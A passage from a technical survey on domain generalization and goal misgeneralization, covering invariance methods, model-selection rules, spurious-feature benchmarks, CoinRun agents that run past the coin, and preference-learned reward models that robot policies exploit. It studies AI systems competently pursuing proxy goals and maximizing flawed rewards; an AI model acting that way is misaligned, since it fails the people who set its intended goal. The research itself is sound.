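CORAL's penalty does not use the labels, so it can discourage reliance on a feature whose distribution changes between environments but can fail to do so when only the feature's relationship to the label changes. In Colored MNIST, about half the images are red in every environment. If a network kept only colour, its features would have nearly the same mean and covariance in every environment, so it would incur almost no penalty, even though colour predicts the label much better in one environment than in another.

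Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) aims for the lowest loss in whichever group of examples is doing worst:

minimize over f: the largest of R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)

In practice, it gives each group a weight and multiplies that weight at every step by exp(η · loss), where η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, one step with η = 1 changes the weights to about 0.35 and 0.65. The next update to the network therefore gives more weight to the second group's loss.

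The effect of Group DRO depends on how the groups are chosen. DomainBed uses the environments as groups. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, while a classifier that relies on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. The colour classifier has the lower worst-case error, so Group DRO would not favour shape. If the groups were instead combinations of label and colour, the colour classifier would be wrong on every example in two of the four groups, and Group DRO would favour shape.

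The equivalent for an agent would be to give the CoinRun levels where the coin is away from the wall their own group. An agent that ran past the coin would do badly in that group, so the group's weight would grow even if it contained few levels. This would address the problem Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, where levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are too rare to affect the average. But someone would first have to identify those levels, which requires knowing or suspecting the proxy goal.

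### Choosing a model without seeing deployment

An algorithm with a penalty weight is only useful if the designer can choose that weight. In ordinary supervised learning, the designer tries several settings and keeps the one with the best score on held-out data from the deployment environment. In domain generalization, no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three substitutes:

- Training-domain validation holds out some examples from every training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on them. It assumes that deployment resembles training.
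- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and scores each model on the environment it missed. It then retrains on all of them with the best settings. It assumes that the deployment environment differs from the training environments in the way that they differ from each other.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it only one look at each of the 20 finished models and do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark, since a real designer would not have these data.

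"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. The choice of rule can matter a lot on Colored MNIST. This effect is hidden in the averages across all seven datasets, and also in the Colored MNIST average, which combines results from testing on each of its three environments in turn. The next table covers only the case where models train on the environments in which colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time, and are tested on the one in which it matches 10% of the time.

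| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0% | 23.1% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Test-domain validation | 28.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 36.8% | 31.1% |

A classifier that follows colour alone gets 10% accuracy. All five methods therefore learned the wrong feature under training-domain validation, although the search included settings of IRM and V-REx that would have done much better. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training environments, so training-domain validation rejects any model that has learned to rely on shape.

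Choosing a model by its accuracy on a held-out training environment does not help either, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments. (IRM's 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 points, which fits one success in three repetitions.) Choosing one of 20 models by its accuracy on the test environment conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information (log₂ 20), but it raised IRM's accuracy by 48 points. IRM can therefore find the intended feature here, but the designer needs evidence from outside the training environments to tell when it has.

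A designer of agents has the same problem. Held-out levels of standard CoinRun reward both goals equally, so the designer can't use a validation score to determine which goal the agent has learned or which value of λ would change it. Holding out one level generator would help only if that generator sometimes put the coin away from the wall. The designer would then already have levels that distinguish the two goals and could train on them.

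DomainBed also tests training with a counterexample environment. Colored MNIST has three environments, one of which has reversed colours. When either of the other two is held out for testing, the training data include the reversed one. Colour then matches the label in about half of the pooled examples, so using it does little to reduce ERM's training error. Under training-domain validation, ERM scored 71.7% and 72.9% on the two held-out environments, close to the 75% maximum achievable from shape alone. IRM scored 72.5% and 73.3%, so the choice between the two methods hardly mattered here.

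*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports a related experiment that added a fourth environment. When colour was related to the label in the usual direction but more weakly in the added environment, the methods' worst-case accuracy was far below their typical accuracy. The gap was much smaller when the added environment reversed the relation. Having an environment that contradicted the spurious feature mattered more than the number of environments.

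Methods for estimating accuracy under distribution shift could in principle replace test-domain validation. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most do well on synthetic image corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

Domain-generalization methods also fail for reasons other than poor model selection. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) breaks the error into components and finds that most algorithms fail on Colored MNIST because they achieve invariance only in the training environments. This fits a theoretical result from Rosenfeld and colleagues that a predictor can satisfy IRM on familiar inputs and still rely on spurious features elsewhere.

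### Whether the datasets contain misleading shortcuts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note in the first version of their paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of DomainBed's seven datasets in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct. For example, a dog should be labeled a dog whether it appears in a sketch or a photograph. Failing to recognize the sketch is closer to a loss of skill than to the competent pursuit of a proxy, so most of DomainBed does not test the failure that matters for goal misgeneralization.

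Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this into a general objection to the benchmarks. Their argument uses a pattern known as accuracy on the line. On most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training set also tend to be more accurate in a new environment, so plotting the two accuracies for many models gives points close to a rising line.

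A harmful spurious feature should break this pattern. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that relies on colour is more accurate in training than one that relies on shape, but far less accurate in the reversed environment. In standard CoinRun, agents that pursue one goal or the other would have equal training scores but very different test scores, so the points would lie on a vertical line.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the misleading correlation must reverse in the new environment or become much weaker relative to noise. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most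 still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are unsuitable for judging methods that remove spurious features, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations in real data.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a gradient-based search to find subsets of similar test examples in widely used benchmarks where accuracy on the line, the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, does not hold. Spurious features may therefore do more harm in these datasets than average accuracy suggests, because the average also includes many unaffected examples. If so, the remedy is to report results for the affected subsets as well as to collect new data.

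The objection weakens DomainBed as evidence that invariance methods cannot help against proxies. The methods tied with ordinary training on sketches and cartoons, but that is little evidence of how they handle a proxy whose correlation with the label reverses. Still, the objection is not evidence that the methods work. Colored MNIST has the kind of reversal that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for, and the methods failed there unless the researchers used test data to select the model.

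### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers who study spurious features often use two other image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, and most of the birds are on the matching background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to predict hair colour, which is correlated with gender. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and misleading attribute (background or gender). A model can have high average accuracy but do badly on a rare group, so researchers report accuracy on the worst group.

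*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces another benchmark for spurious features, points out that these datasets have no unseen test environment. All four groups appear in training, though some are rare. The datasets therefore resemble a game in which a small share of training levels distinguish the intended goal from its proxy. Standard CoinRun has no such levels.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by leaving one minority group out of the labelled training data. They did the same with a version of Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy on the missing group.

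| Method | Images of the missing group used to train the model | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO | None | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| CORAL | Unlabelled | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Kim and colleagues' method, tuned without labels from the missing group | Unlabelled | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Kim and colleagues' method, standard tuning | Unlabelled | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
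| Group DRO, with the missing group restored | Labelled | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Group DRO beat ERM by 13 points on Waterbirds and 27 on CelebA using only the addition of group labels, which identify the examples that contradict the spurious feature. These gains, many times larger than any in the DomainBed averages, were possible because the training data still included one group that breaks the correlation. Restoring labelled images of the missing group brought Group DRO to about 90% on both datasets.

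Last-layer retraining requires less computation than other ways of using a few balanced examples. The designer trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits only its final layer on a small dataset in which the misleading attribute doesn't predict the label. For a bird classifier misled by backgrounds, this can work only if the network has learned to represent the bird as well as the background.

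The method that Kim and colleagues propose is a form of domain adaptation, so it sees images from the missing group but not their labels. It works as follows:

1. Train one network on all the labelled data and keep its features.
2. Draw ten random subsamples of the labelled data and fit a simple classifier on these features to each. The subsamples contain the groups in different proportions, so the classifiers differ in how they label unfamiliar images.
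3. Label the new images with a weighted mixture of the ten classifiers. Within set limits, choose the weights and small changes to the images' features that make the current model's loss as high as possible.
4. Train the final model to reduce that loss, and repeat.

This raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 48.4% to 87.3% with only 56 unlabelled images of the missing group. CORAL and several other adaptation methods used the same images but gained little or did worse than ERM. Kim and colleagues explain that these methods match the overall distribution of features between the two sets of images, and may match the backgrounds instead of the birds.

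A designer could not count on a result this good, for two reasons. First, the standard tuning used ten labelled images per class from the target data, and accuracy on CelebA fell by nine points without them. Second, each group is one combination of label and attribute, so every image in the missing group has the same label. A classifier could score well on that group by predicting its label too often, and the table does not include accuracy on the other three groups.

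The near-failure on Colored MNIST probably comes from its noisy labels. If the missing group is green images with the label 1, every green image in the labelled data has the label 0. Shape is still wrong a quarter of the time, so a model can fit the green images better by using colour. In Waterbirds, the bird reliably predicts the label, so the background and the bird can fit the labelled images equally well. Unlabelled images helped in this case, but did little when the proxy fit the labelled data better. On this reading, standard CoinRun is closer to Waterbirds, because the intended goal and the proxy earn the same reward in training.

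### Stronger baselines and large pretrained models

Both ERM and its competitors have improved since DomainBed. *ERM++* (2023) keeps the ERM objective but improves the training procedure. It is a better starting point than the DomainBed baseline for more recent methods that build on ERM, and it beat plain ERM by 15% with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. A method that beats the 2021 DomainBed baseline may therefore still lose to well-tuned ordinary training.

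Some newer methods beat ERM by more than one point. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM, 83.5% for CORAL, 85.5% for an invariance method named Fishr and 87.3% for GMoE. But ERM scored 85.5% on PACS in DomainBed, the same as Fishr here, so part of the apparent progress depends on which ERM result is used as the baseline. GMoE also changes the network to a mixture of experts, in which different parts process different inputs, so its lead cannot be attributed to a training objective alone.

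The larger change has been in pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) observe that networks pretrained on web-scale data have greatly raised benchmark scores, but that it is unclear whether the methods for training them further have improved. If a model was pretrained on millions of sketches and cartoons from the web, classifying another sketch does not require it to generalize to a new environment.

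*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard domain-generalization benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because pretraining data included similar images. A statistical measure of how unfamiliar an input is poorly separates the environments within these benchmarks, and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, does well on them without further training. The paper instead evaluates models on a wider range of datasets after training them on ordinary labelled photographs.

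Large-scale pretraining might reduce goal misgeneralization by giving a model better features, but it does not determine which of them later reward training will reinforce. Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, criticizes the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and says some critical situations need models that are more robust to spurious correlations.

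Recent reviews still accept DomainBed's lesson that methods should be compared under consistent evaluation. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also cites WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets that includes satellite images and tissue samples, where large performance gaps remain even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks. Its benchmark applies the same controls to nine methods for multimodal data.

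ERM is also hard to beat for classifiers built on large language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B was 8.4 points less accurate on datasets left out of training. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, including several ways of reweighting the examples and an adversarial method that hides which dataset an example came from. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, though the researchers do not claim to have tuned the methods exhaustively.

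The largest loss came from subspace projection, which removes the directions in the model's activations that identify the source dataset. Those directions overlapped with the ones that separated malicious prompts from harmless ones, so removing them also damaged that separation. Deleting the proxy from an agent's features would cause the same problem if its network represented the coin and the end wall in overlapping directions.

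## Invariance methods applied to agents and reward models

Benchmarks such as DomainBed use a fixed set of test images, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a small change in its policy can lead it into situations that were rare or absent in training. Langosco and colleagues point out that this also happens during training, because each policy update changes the data for later updates. Agents also get less feedback than classifiers. A classifier gets a correct label for every training image, but an agent that must find a key, unlock a door and cross a room may get a single reward at the end, with no indication of which actions earned it.

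A designer applying invariance methods to an agent must decide what should be invariant. It could be the agent's representation of its surroundings, its policy, its value estimate (a prediction of future reward) or, if the reward is learned, the reward model. Most experiments so far have dealt with lost skills rather than wrong goals.

### Invariant state representations

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) studies environments that share the same underlying states, effects of actions and rewards but differ in their observations, as when someone moves a robot's camera. It models them as block MDPs (Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent's task), in which each observation identifies a single underlying state. The aim is to learn a representation that keeps the state and drops everything else.

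The representation needs more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the current reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. Zhang and colleagues therefore work backwards:

1. Find the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every training environment.
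2. Find the variables that predict those variables one time step later, again in the same way everywhere.
3. Repeat until the search finds nothing new.

This procedure assumes linear relationships, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network that splits each observation into a shared part and a part specific to the environment. The shared part must predict the reward and help predict the next observation. They also train a classifier to identify the environment from the shared part, and train the network to make that classifier fail.

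Zhang and colleagues tested their method with a complete reinforcement-learning agent on a version of CartPole in which the agent has to swing the pole upright. They added slight noise to the true state and gave the agent extra, noise-free inputs that were multiples of the true state. The multiplier was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test environment. The misleading inputs were the more precise ones, as colour was in Colored MNIST. The new method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than ordinary training on the pooled data or IRM applied to the value estimate. In a separate test on predicting the movements of a simulated cheetah against new background colours, they found IRM "very brittle to tune".

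These are failures of capability. An agent that reads its position as three times the true value will lose control of the pole, but it has not taken up a different goal. In CoinRun, a good representation would not determine the agent's goal. It would have to keep the coin, which gives the reward, and the walls, which limit where the agent can go, but a policy that used it could still ignore the coin and run right.

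Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how wrong the value estimates can be under a learned model of the environment:

error in value ≤ (J_R + γ · L · J_D) / (1 − γ)

J_R and J_D are the model's largest errors in predicting rewards and next states, L measures how sharply values can change between similar states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 allows a value error of 1. J_R and J_D must also cover all observations, including those that never occurred in training. In CoinRun, a model that predicts a reward of 10 at the end wall makes no error on the standard levels, but its error is 10 when the coin is elsewhere, which makes the limit too loose to be useful.

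### Invariant policies

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applies IRM's invariance requirement to the policy. It replaces the loss in IRM's objective with expected total reward, so the learned policy must do at least as well in every training environment as any other policy that uses the same features.

The IPO algorithm treats the search for an invariant policy as a game. Each training environment has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them all. The algorithm updates one policy at a time, holding the others fixed, to raise the average policy's reward in the updated policy's environment. Under some technical assumptions, the average policy is invariant exactly when no change to a single policy would raise that reward.

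Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with ordinary training on pooled environments in three tasks:

| Task and measure | Training environments | Test environment | Ordinary training | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, average cost (lower is better) | Five sets of 1,000 distracting inputs | A new set | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Coloured keys, average reward | Red keys and green keys | Grey keys | 0.80 | 0.85 |
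| Door opening, success rate | Hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 | Hinge friction of 1.5 | 78.2% | 81.0% |

The improvement was clearest in linear control, where a controller that knew the true state would have had a cost of 32.1. But the simpler remedy of adding a second layer to the controller also reduced the cost, to 64.5. It did better than IPO when there were only 100 distracting inputs.

In the key task, the agent needs a key to unlock a door and is rewarded only for reaching the goal behind it. Both methods scored 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, their scores differed by 0.05, which is only about 1.3 standard errors because the ordinary method's scores varied so much over ten training runs. IPO's scores were more consistent. Grey was a hard test because the software represents colours as numbers, and the number for grey is the furthest from those for red and green. An agent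 that cannot handle a grey key has lost a skill, because it still needs the key to reach the goal.

The door task is more relevant to goal misgeneralization, even though the difference in success rates was small. The robot could open a door with the inside of its hook or by pushing with the outside, which is less reliable when the hinge is stiff. In five runs, ordinary training produced three policies that used the outside, one that used the inside and one that mixed the two. IPO produced a policy that used the inside every time. All of these policies pursue the same goal, so this is still a difference in capability. But IPO did change which of several workable solutions training found, and an agent's goal can also depend on which solution training finds.

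The slight difference in friction between the two training environments gave IPO some basis for its choice. Standard CoinRun has no such difference. If the designer put the levels with a displaced coin into a separate environment, IPO would give that environment its own policy and update that policy as often as the others, even if the environment contained few levels. Like Group DRO, this might give those rare levels more influence on training, but it would require the designer to identify them first.

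Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sonar and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun or the cheese maze. Sonar and colleagues cite an experiment in which V-REx improved agents whose observations included noisy copies of the true state, but that experiment also tested skill. These results therefore do not show whether IRM, V-REx or Group DRO would make a CoinRun agent go to the coin.

### Why a correct value estimate may not correct the policy

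Zhang and colleagues applied IRM to the critic, which estimates value. In many agents, a separate component, the actor, chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents of this kind on CoinRun, and the two components learned different proxies. The critic assigned high value to the end wall, but the actor ran through a permeable wall in all 114 cases.

Langosco and colleagues infer that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. Their experiment does not show this directly, because the critic was also wrong, but the way such agents learn supports the inference. In simplified form, training makes an action more likely when this quantity is positive:

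A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. On standard CoinRun levels, the coin is always beside the wall, so a critic whose estimates depend on the coin and one whose estimates depend on the wall can give the same estimates everywhere. A is then the same at every step, and the actor learns the same thing from either critic. Their feedback would differ only on a level with the coin elsewhere. After training, a PPO agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so a correct estimate would not stop it from running past the coin.

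An invariance penalty on the critic could still affect the actor indirectly, because the two share image-processing layers in Langosco and colleagues' network. The argument also does not apply to an agent that has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest estimated value. If those estimates were correct in every situation, the agent would always act correctly.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

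In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. The simplest version trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of the expert, the light predicts braking very well, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car may not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were hidden, the network would have to learn from the road.

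More information can make an imitation learner perform worse. de Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving simulations, in which some networks also received the car's recent path as input. These networks predicted the expert's actions better than those without it, but they drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

Causal confusion is usually a failure of capability, as when a self-driving car does not brake for pedestrians. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work treated causal confusion as a complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour, but that it can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal, as in CoinRun.

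de Haan and colleagues do not look for stable relationships in the recordings. Their remedy collects new evidence:

1. Convert each observation into separate variables, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in the video game Pong.
2. Train one network that can imitate the expert using any subset of these variables. Pong had 30 variables, which gives more than a billion subsets.
3. Run policies that use different subsets and record the total reward of each. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
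4. Estimate from the results how much each variable helps, and keep the best subset.

They tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games, adding the agent's previous action to each observation as a misleading cue. With trial runs, the method identified the right variables in both control tasks within tens of episodes. In Pong and one other game, it matched an imitator that had never seen the misleading cue. Asking the expert helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games. The method also needs variables that are properly separated. When the researchers mixed the variables of one control task, the method's score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. They had not tested it in realistic settings.

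Trial runs on standard CoinRun levels would not provide the evidence that this method needs, because both goals earn the same reward there.

Later methods need less interaction. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, require only that the designer can choose the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a variable that influenced the expert. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) learns entirely from recordings, but its designers must know in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action.

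### Reward models learned from preferences

When nobody can write down a suitable reward function, designers often train a reward model on comparisons between pairs of behaviours. In the usual model of these choices, r(A) and r(B) are the total learned rewards of behaviours A and B, and the probability that a person prefers B is:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If B's reward is one point higher than A's, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

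Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how learning a reward from preferences can fail even when the reward model appears accurate. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Policy's success rate with the learned reward | Policy's success rate with the true reward |
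|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models rated these poor policies above the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in maximizing the learned reward. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front during training. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

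These policies competently pursued the wrong outcome, but Tien and colleagues distinguish their failure from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training, because here the training reward was wrong. The reward model's training data had the same kind of ambiguity as a CoinRun agent's, since signed and absolute distance match as long as the spoon stays in front of the mouth.

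The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of the policy's performance, because those comparisons resembled its training data. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, including situations that no comparison covered. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

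Removing irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding. The misleading input in feeding was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on that input, so choosing which inputs to keep cannot correct the way the model uses it. Tien and colleagues also penalized the policy for straying from the reward model's training data, which made performance worse. They suggest asking people which features are irrelevant and collecting new comparisons as the policy learns.

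### Shortcuts in reward models for language models

Reward models that judge a language model's answers can also learn shortcuts. People often prefer longer answers, for example, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, examined this problem in multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images. They trained a model on each of three preference datasets (VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V) and tested it on the other two, which gave six shifted settings. Average accuracy was 91.4% on new examples from the training dataset but 68.1% in the shifted settings.

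The problem arose largely because the models could judge answers without using the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy within each dataset fell by only 1.2 points on average. The text-only model reached 99.5% on POVID, whose creators made the rejected answers by adding false details to good ones. The wording of those additions often revealed which answer was worse.

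Length was one of the cues. The preferred answer was the longer one in 67.8% of the RLHF-V training pairs and 59.8% of the VLFeedback pairs, but in only 31.5% of the POVID pairs. An invariance method that treated the three datasets as separate environments would therefore have some of the variation it needs to identify length as unreliable. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test data, the text-only models remained almost as accurate. The models must have been using other cues as well, so correcting for length would not have been enough.

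Li and colleagues do not use an invariance penalty, and their method needs only one training dataset. They train a text-only model alongside the full model and multiply each example's loss by this weight:

weight = text-only loss / (full model's loss + text-only loss)

Suppose the full model has a loss of 0.3 on each of two examples. If the text-only model's loss is 0.1 on one and 1.2 on the other, the weights are 0.25 and 0.8. Training therefore concentrates on examples where the text alone is misleading or insufficient. Li and colleagues compare this method to Group DRO, but it doesn't require group labels.

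The method raised average accuracy over the six shifted settings from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Two smaller versions of the model gained 6.4 and 6.8 points in the shifted settings. The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question in MM-Vet, a test of image understanding. The answers scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V chose them, and 44.5 when the reweighted model chose them.

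This gain is larger than any in the DomainBed averages. To get it, the researchers had to guess that the shortcut was in the text, but they did not have to know which words or phrases were misleading. The same reweighting would not help CoinRun agents, whose reward was already correct. A twin agent that could not see the coin would do as well as the full agent on every standard level, so there would be no basis for giving any level more weight.

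## Adding varied examples to the training distribution

When the coin is beside the wall in every training level, a designer can also move it in some of them. Agents that go to the coin then earn more reward than agents that go to the wall, so ordinary training favors them. This requires no penalty term, environment labels or second model.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was placed at random. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels got the coin far more reliably in tests where its position was always random. Larger shares helped further. An agent that ignored the coin in that 2% of levels would have lost an average of at most 0.2 of the 10 points available per level, so a small difference in reward was enough to produce the improvement.

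The researchers counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, on levels like those in training. They then counted misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level, on levels with a randomly placed coin. The capability count is a useful check on the misgeneralization count, because an agent that always died early would never reach the end and so would seem not to misgeneralize.

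An agent that runs right will hit some randomly placed coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Even the agents trained without any displaced coins failed less often than this baseline, so seeing the coin probably influenced them somewhat. That may partly explain why so few displaced coins made such a difference.

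Some of the randomly placed coins must have landed at the end of the level or on the only route to it, where an agent that runs right collects them anyway. The share of levels that distinguished getting the coin from running right was therefore below 2%.

CoinRun's layouts were already varied, and Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing goal misgeneralization took diversity "of a different sort". Training on new arrangements of obstacles makes an agent better at running right, but only levels with the coin in a different place make running right a worse policy than getting the coin.

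### Moving the cheese a short way in every maze

Langosco and colleagues also tried changing every level slightly. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze, and increased the size of the region from 1 (a fixed position) to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

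One possible explanation is that a slightly different proxy still worked. When the cheese moves around near the upper right corner, an agent that goes to the exact corner loses reward. An agent that heads for the upper right and then looks for the cheese loses almost nothing, but it will still fail when the cheese is at the lower left. In CoinRun, the displaced coins could be anywhere accessible in the level, so no similar proxy would have worked. If this explanation is right, a few examples that differ greatly from the usual pattern can help more than many that differ slightly.

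### How many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the necessary share more finely in three grid-world tasks modelled on the earlier ones. For each task, they wrote one generator that produces mostly distinguishing levels and another that produces mostly non-distinguishing ones, then mixed their levels. The share from the first generator, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. In ordinary training, they drew a fresh batch of levels from the mixture for each update. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

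| Task | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Go right | Large improvement at 2%, the smallest share tested |

Below these thresholds, the agents still earned high reward on non-distinguishing levels and high proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills but misgeneralized the goal.

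The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In two of the grid worlds, a designer who relied on it would have used about a fifth of the levels needed.

The threshold depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent observes. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives a stack of grids, each marking the location of an object. The researchers marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on only one, to give the network a slight bias towards the dish. When they marked the dish on only one grid, even ordinary training became fairly robust at small values of α. Adding more grids for the dish made it much more likely to fail. Agents that see pixels have no such grids, but a large or bright proxy might have a similar effect.

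Longer training can make up for some of the shortage. With α at 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, extra training had diminishing returns, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most methods that select levels deliberately had achieved within 200 million.

### How a proxy-seeking agent can pass training

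These results are consistent with Theorem 1 of the same paper, which proves that a proxy-seeking agent can pass training when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose training uses 1,000 levels, 2% of them are distinguishing, and training stops once the policy is within 3% of the optimum. Rewards are scaled so that an agent can earn at most 1 per level.

A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the 980 non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the other 20, so its average loss is at most 20/1,000, or 0.02. This is below the allowance of 0.03, so training may stop with this policy.

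Now suppose that 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that the policy loses more than half of the attainable reward in each. Its average loss is then more than 0.45 of the attainable reward, although the policy was nearly optimal in training and its behaviour has not changed.

Training to within 1% of the optimum would remove the theorem's guarantee that such a policy can pass, but the policy still might. If it lost only 0.4 on each distinguishing level, perhaps because it reached the cheese late, its average loss would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. This is within 1%, so the policy would pass even though the training set includes those levels.

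The theorem concerns only what is possible. In practice, each displaced coin may move the policy slightly toward the intended goal, and these small changes may add up over hundreds of millions of training steps. The CoinRun result shows that this can happen when the coin is displaced in 2% of training levels.

A designer who looks only at the average training score could still have trouble telling whether it has happened, because an agent that falls into pits in 2% of levels can have the same score as one that ignores the coin in 2% of levels. Reporting scores on the distinguishing levels separately would expose the difference, if the designer knows which levels they are.

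### Whether later training replaces an earlier goal

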